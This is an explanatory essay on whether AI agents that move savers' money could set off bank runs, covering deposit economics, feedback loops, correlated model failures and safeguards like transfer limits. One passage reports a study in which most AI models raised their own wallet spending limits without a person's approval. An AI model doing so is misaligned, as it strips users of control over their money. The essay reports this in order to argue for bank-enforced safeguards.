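BTC-ECHO reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, published an essay titled "Is an agentic bank run coming?" on 27 September 2026. American checking accounts paid an average of 0.1 per cent interest, while eleven accounts he listed from online banks and financial technology companies paid 3.3 to 5 per cent. At 0.1 per cent, $10,000 earns about $10 a year, compared with $500 at 5 per cent, according to World Journal's *AI幫發財 Muse能自動轉帳賺優利 恐成新型「銀行擠兌」*.

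Much of this money stays where it is because moving it takes time, and Slok thinks agents could soon remove that obstacle. He warns that if every household used agents to get the best return on its cash, banks could lose many of the cheap deposits they rely on to make loans. Apollo is also a lender, so it may gain business if banks lend less.

Banks earn about two-thirds of their revenue by paying depositors less than they charge borrowers, according to iProUP's *La IA podría generar pérdidas de u$s47.000 millones al año*. Suppose the bank's 10,000 customers each keep $10,000 in a checking account that pays 0.1 per cent. The bank holds $10 million of this $100 million in cash and lends the other $90 million at 6 per cent, which brings in $5.4 million a year. It pays depositors $100,000 and spends $3.4 million on staff, branches and bad loans, leaving a profit of $1.9 million.

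If agents find a 4 per cent rate elsewhere for half the deposits, the bank has to match it or borrow replacement money at a similar rate. Its interest bill then rises to $2.05 million, and its profit becomes a loss of $50,000.

Three of the largest American banks, JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo, together hold about $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3 per cent on that money would cost them about $47 billion a year, almost half their combined profits, according to iProUP. Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI could soon get you more interest on your money* cites a Reuters analysis of more than 500 American banks, which estimated that they would pay $79 billion more in interest a year if $3.8 trillion in savings moved to accounts paying 4 per cent. That would eliminate the profits of 32 of the banks. The extra interest is about 2 per cent of the savings moved, so much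 of this money presumably earns some interest already.

American households had about $5.4 trillion in checking accounts and cash at the end of June, according to Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis data cited in World Journal's *AI協助家庭理財追高利 經濟學家：恐引爆銀行擠兌潮*. That figure is plausible given the $7.12 trillion that PYMNTS's *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* reports for consumer and business checking accounts together. If all 10 million people with Muse accounts in October had moved $10,000 each, they would have moved $100 billion, less than 2 per cent of the $5.4 trillion.

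### What savers gain

Savers would gain most of what banks lost. Moving $54 billion from accounts paying 0.1 per cent to accounts paying 4 per cent would earn them about $2.1 billion more a year. Korea JoongAng Daily calls the interest people now miss out on a "laziness tax". Someone who paid $20 a month for an agent just to move her savings would need to transfer about $4,900 to a 5 per cent account to break even.

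A Korean service shows that automation can get customers better terms. Since February 2026, approved companies have been able to check a customer's income and credit score, with her consent, and automatically ask her bank for a lower rate on a loan. By the end of July, about 162,000 people had saved an average of 610,000 won (roughly $460) each.

Banks might make up for the lost income by adding monthly fees to checking accounts or charging more for loans. People without agents could then be worse off, as they could when other people's agents haggle over insurance.

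### A slow drain and a sudden run

In Slok's scenario, customers leave because they want more interest, so their bank can keep them by paying more. He calls this a run, but in a bank run customers leave because they fear the bank will fail, and a better rate won't reassure them.

Money that leaves one bank in search of interest also often goes to another bank. Beliūnas (2026), in *The Agentic Bank Run is coming for banking’s cheapest money*, argues that most of it stays in the banking system and that agents threaten banks' profits long before they threaten their deposits. Raisin, a company that helps savers find better rates, has placed more than $80 billion with over 250 banks, according to PYMNTS. The banking system could therefore keep lending even if some banks shrank, though borrowers might have to pay more.

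In a run, the order in which customers withdraw matters. The bank in the example has $10 million in cash and $90 million in loans. If it had to sell the loans quickly, it might get only 80 cents on the dollar, or $72 million. It could then repay the first 8,200 customers, but the last 1,800 would get nothing from the bank. If everyone waited until borrowers repaid their loans, the bank could repay every customer. But each customer who expects others to withdraw has a reason to withdraw before them.

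A bank can fail because withdrawals come too fast, even if it could pay out the same amount over a longer period. Suppose the bank can borrow $2 million an hour against its loans. If customers withdraw $40 million at an even pace over two days, it can pay them. If their agents withdraw the same amount in ten minutes, the bank has only its $10 million in cash and about $330,000 in new borrowing to pay them with.

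In *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, Rajan and Ruaño (2026) argue that traditional models explain why people join runs but do little to explain how their beliefs spread in real time. Their simulation uses language models as depositors. Its banks pay withdrawals from cash first, then sell assets at a discount, and can process only a limited number of withdrawals at once.

Silicon Valley Bank lost $42 billion in deposits in a single day in March 2023, as Datos Insights' *The Coming Epistemological Crisis Will Test Banking’s Trust Infrastructure* recounts. Its customers used banking apps and read about its troubles on social media, but they still had to decide to withdraw their money. Most of that money was above the $250,000 limit on American deposit insurance. The driver's $10,000 would be fully insured, so she has little reason to join a run. But if transfers take her agent almost no effort,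 it might move the money anyway, just in case.

Agents looking for higher interest can also cause a sudden outflow. People will get agents at different times, so deposits should leave traditional accounts gradually at first. But once agents manage the money, a small rise in a rival bank's rate could lead thousands of them to move it within minutes. A bank that attracted those deposits with a high rate could lose them just as fast, so it could not safely use them for five-year loans. News of lower profits could also set off a run.

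### Barr's speech and what banks have seen

Barr discussed both causes, higher rates elsewhere and signs of trouble, in his speech in Milan on 16 November. Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026), which draws on the Federal Reserve's published text of the speech, reports that he warned of runs that could develop within minutes, before banks could raise cash or regulators step in. He spoke for himself, not for the Federal Reserve's board.

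Barr also said that large banks already find agents trying to act in customers' accounts and cannot verify the agents or their authority. He named no banks and didn't say how many attempts there were, so his speech doesn't show how common they are or whether any succeeded. It also doesn't show that agents have caused a bank run.

CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports that 87 per cent of the people surveyed for the Federal Reserve's latest stability report named AI as a risk to the financial system. The worries it lists are cyberattacks, the complicated financing of AI companies, and a fall in share prices if AI earnings disappoint, so the survey is only weak evidence that financial experts expect agents to cause bank runs.

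### Why a run by agents may be far off

Several days after Slok's essay, *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026, American Banker) reported that technical hurdles and depositors' inertia made it unlikely that Muse or another agent would soon move all consumers' deposits out of their banks.

Muse's connection to bank accounts is one such hurdle. Through Plaid, a company that links apps to financial institutions, Muse can view balances, transactions, investments and mortgages. PYMNTS notes that Plaid's announcement did not describe Muse moving money between banks. BTC-ECHO wrote that Muse already moved money by itself, which goes beyond what Plaid announced. Some banks also restrict agents' access to accounts. But the technology for moving spare cash exists. In August the start-up Rivo launched a service that moves idle balances into Treasury bills (short-term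 government debt) and returns the money in time for customers to pay what they owe.

Inertia could last even when agents can move money. iProUP lists reasons to leave money in a checking account, such as covering automatic payments and having cash for emergencies. Many households may not trust a technology company with their savings, and it is unclear who would pay if an agent sent money to the wrong place. Still, a person has to overcome her inertia only once, to set up a standing instruction. After that, inertia makes her more likely to leave it on.

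Banks can also offer the same service themselves. JPMorgan is working on a tool called Smart Cash that would automatically move clients' money between checking accounts and better-paying investments. Bank of America's analysts expect banks to build their own AI tools, which would reduce the risk, according to Mediafax's *IA ar putea da peste cap sistemul bancar*. But one of those analysts, Ebrahim Poonawala, called the movement of spare cash to higher-paying accounts a real threat to banks' interest margins. These views are compatible, because a bank that moves the money itself keeps the customer but earns less from her.

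Parkiet reports that an index of American bank shares had fallen just over 10 per cent from its peak by late September, and that Axios linked some of the fall to Muse. Muse may explain only part of it, because the peak was on 17 August, three weeks before Muse launched.

### Errors, feedback loops and common failures

Hammond and colleagues describe two broader risks that apply here. Network effects occur when a small change in one part of a connected system spreads to the rest. Destabilising dynamics occur when agents keep reacting to one another and their reactions build up.

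Errors can spread when agents pass information along. In a small experiment reported by Hammond and colleagues, a language model repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. The share of factual questions it could answer correctly from the text fell from about 96 per cent to below 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite. Similarly, an agent that garbled a report on a bank's finances could mislead other agents. There seems to be no documented case of this among personal agents, which still rarely exchange information.

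The American "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 involved a documented feedback loop. According to the regulators' report, an automated program was selling futures contracts worth $4.1 billion at a pace that rose with trading volume. Fast traders bought the contracts and resold them to one another, which increased the volume, so the program sold faster even as prices fell. These were simple programs, not language-model agents. A similar loop could occur in a bank run if agents treated other customers' withdrawals as a sign of trouble, so that withdrawals led to more withdrawals.

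Small differences between agents can determine how far a feedback loop goes. Suppose a bank has 100 customers, each with an agent that can withdraw their money. One agent withdraws on a rumour, another when it detects one withdrawal, a third when it detects two, and so on until all the customers have left. If the second agent had waited for two withdrawals instead of one, only the first customer would have left. This makes bank runs hard to predict from a survey of customers' average nervousness.

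Agents can all fail in the same way without any contact between them. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, because they all ran the same software. A bad update to a popular AI model could similarly lead millions of agents to make the same mistake. No such failure of personal agents seems to be on record. In November 2026, Boris Vujčić, vice-president of the European Central Bank, drew attention to financial institutions' reliance on a small group of technology suppliers for critical services.

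### What could slow a run, and what it would cost users

A daily limit on an agent's transfers would slow a run and cost most savers little. Suppose the limit is $2,000. A saver moving $10,000 to an account paying 5 per cent would need five days, and would lose less than $3 in interest compared with moving it all at once. The bank with 10,000 customers would lose at most $20 million on the first day instead of $100 million, which gives it time to borrow. But the limit could cause real trouble for someone who needs the full sum to buy a house, unless she can make the transfer herself.

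The bank should enforce the limit, because an agent may not stay within a limit it can change. According to BTC-ECHO's *Bankansturm in Minuten?*, researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale found that nine of ten AI models could raise their own spending limits on digital wallets without a person's approval.

A delay on large transfers works in a similar way. A one-day wait on $10,000 costs the saver about $1.34 in extra interest and gives her time to stop a mistake or fraud. Danny Lohrfink, a co-founder of Wealth.com, points out in The Daily Upside's *Why Some Banks Are Blocking AI Access* that a wire transfer can't be undone. During the flash crash, a five-second halt in the futures market was enough to steady prices there.

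A delay does more harm to a customer with uninsured money in a bank that really is failing. People may also withdraw their money sooner if they expect a bank to impose a delay. In 2023 American regulators abolished a rule that let money market funds suspend withdrawals in a crisis, partly because the prospect of a suspension seemed to encourage investors to leave early. A short delay that always applies avoids this problem better than one a bank can impose when it gets into trouble.

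Special rules for agents work only if banks can recognise them. *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) reported in June that, according to two industry leaders, banks hadn't designed their fraud and identity checks for software acting as the customer. Barr wants strict authentication, technical limits on what agents can do, and the customer's explicit consent to each action. Identification would help banks stop impostors but, as with shops, would also make honest agents easier to block.

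Approving each action would take some of the time the agent is supposed to save. If the agent moved money once a week and the saver took two minutes to check each transfer, she would spend about 1 hour and 45 minutes a year. At $30 an hour, that time is worth $52, compared with a gain of $490 on $10,000. She might accept that, but people who face frequent requests tend to approve them without reading. In a panic, she might also approve the withdrawal immediately.

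A greater variety of models would make it less likely that all agents fail together, but a little variety can make things worse. Suppose the 10,000 customers of the bank with $10 million in cash divide equally among several models, and each model has an independent 1 per cent chance of misreading a headline and withdrawing all its users' money within minutes.

| Models in use | Withdrawn if one model errs | Chance that withdrawals exceed the bank's cash |
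|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | 1% |
| 4 | $25 million | 3.9% |
| 10 | $10 million | 0.4% |

With four models, an error is more likely, and a single error is still enough to use up the cash. With ten, the bank runs short only if at least two models err at once. But models with overlapping training data, which Barr discusses, may make the same mistakes, and ten of them could then offer little more protection than one. Variety is also worse for some users if it means they get a less capable agent.
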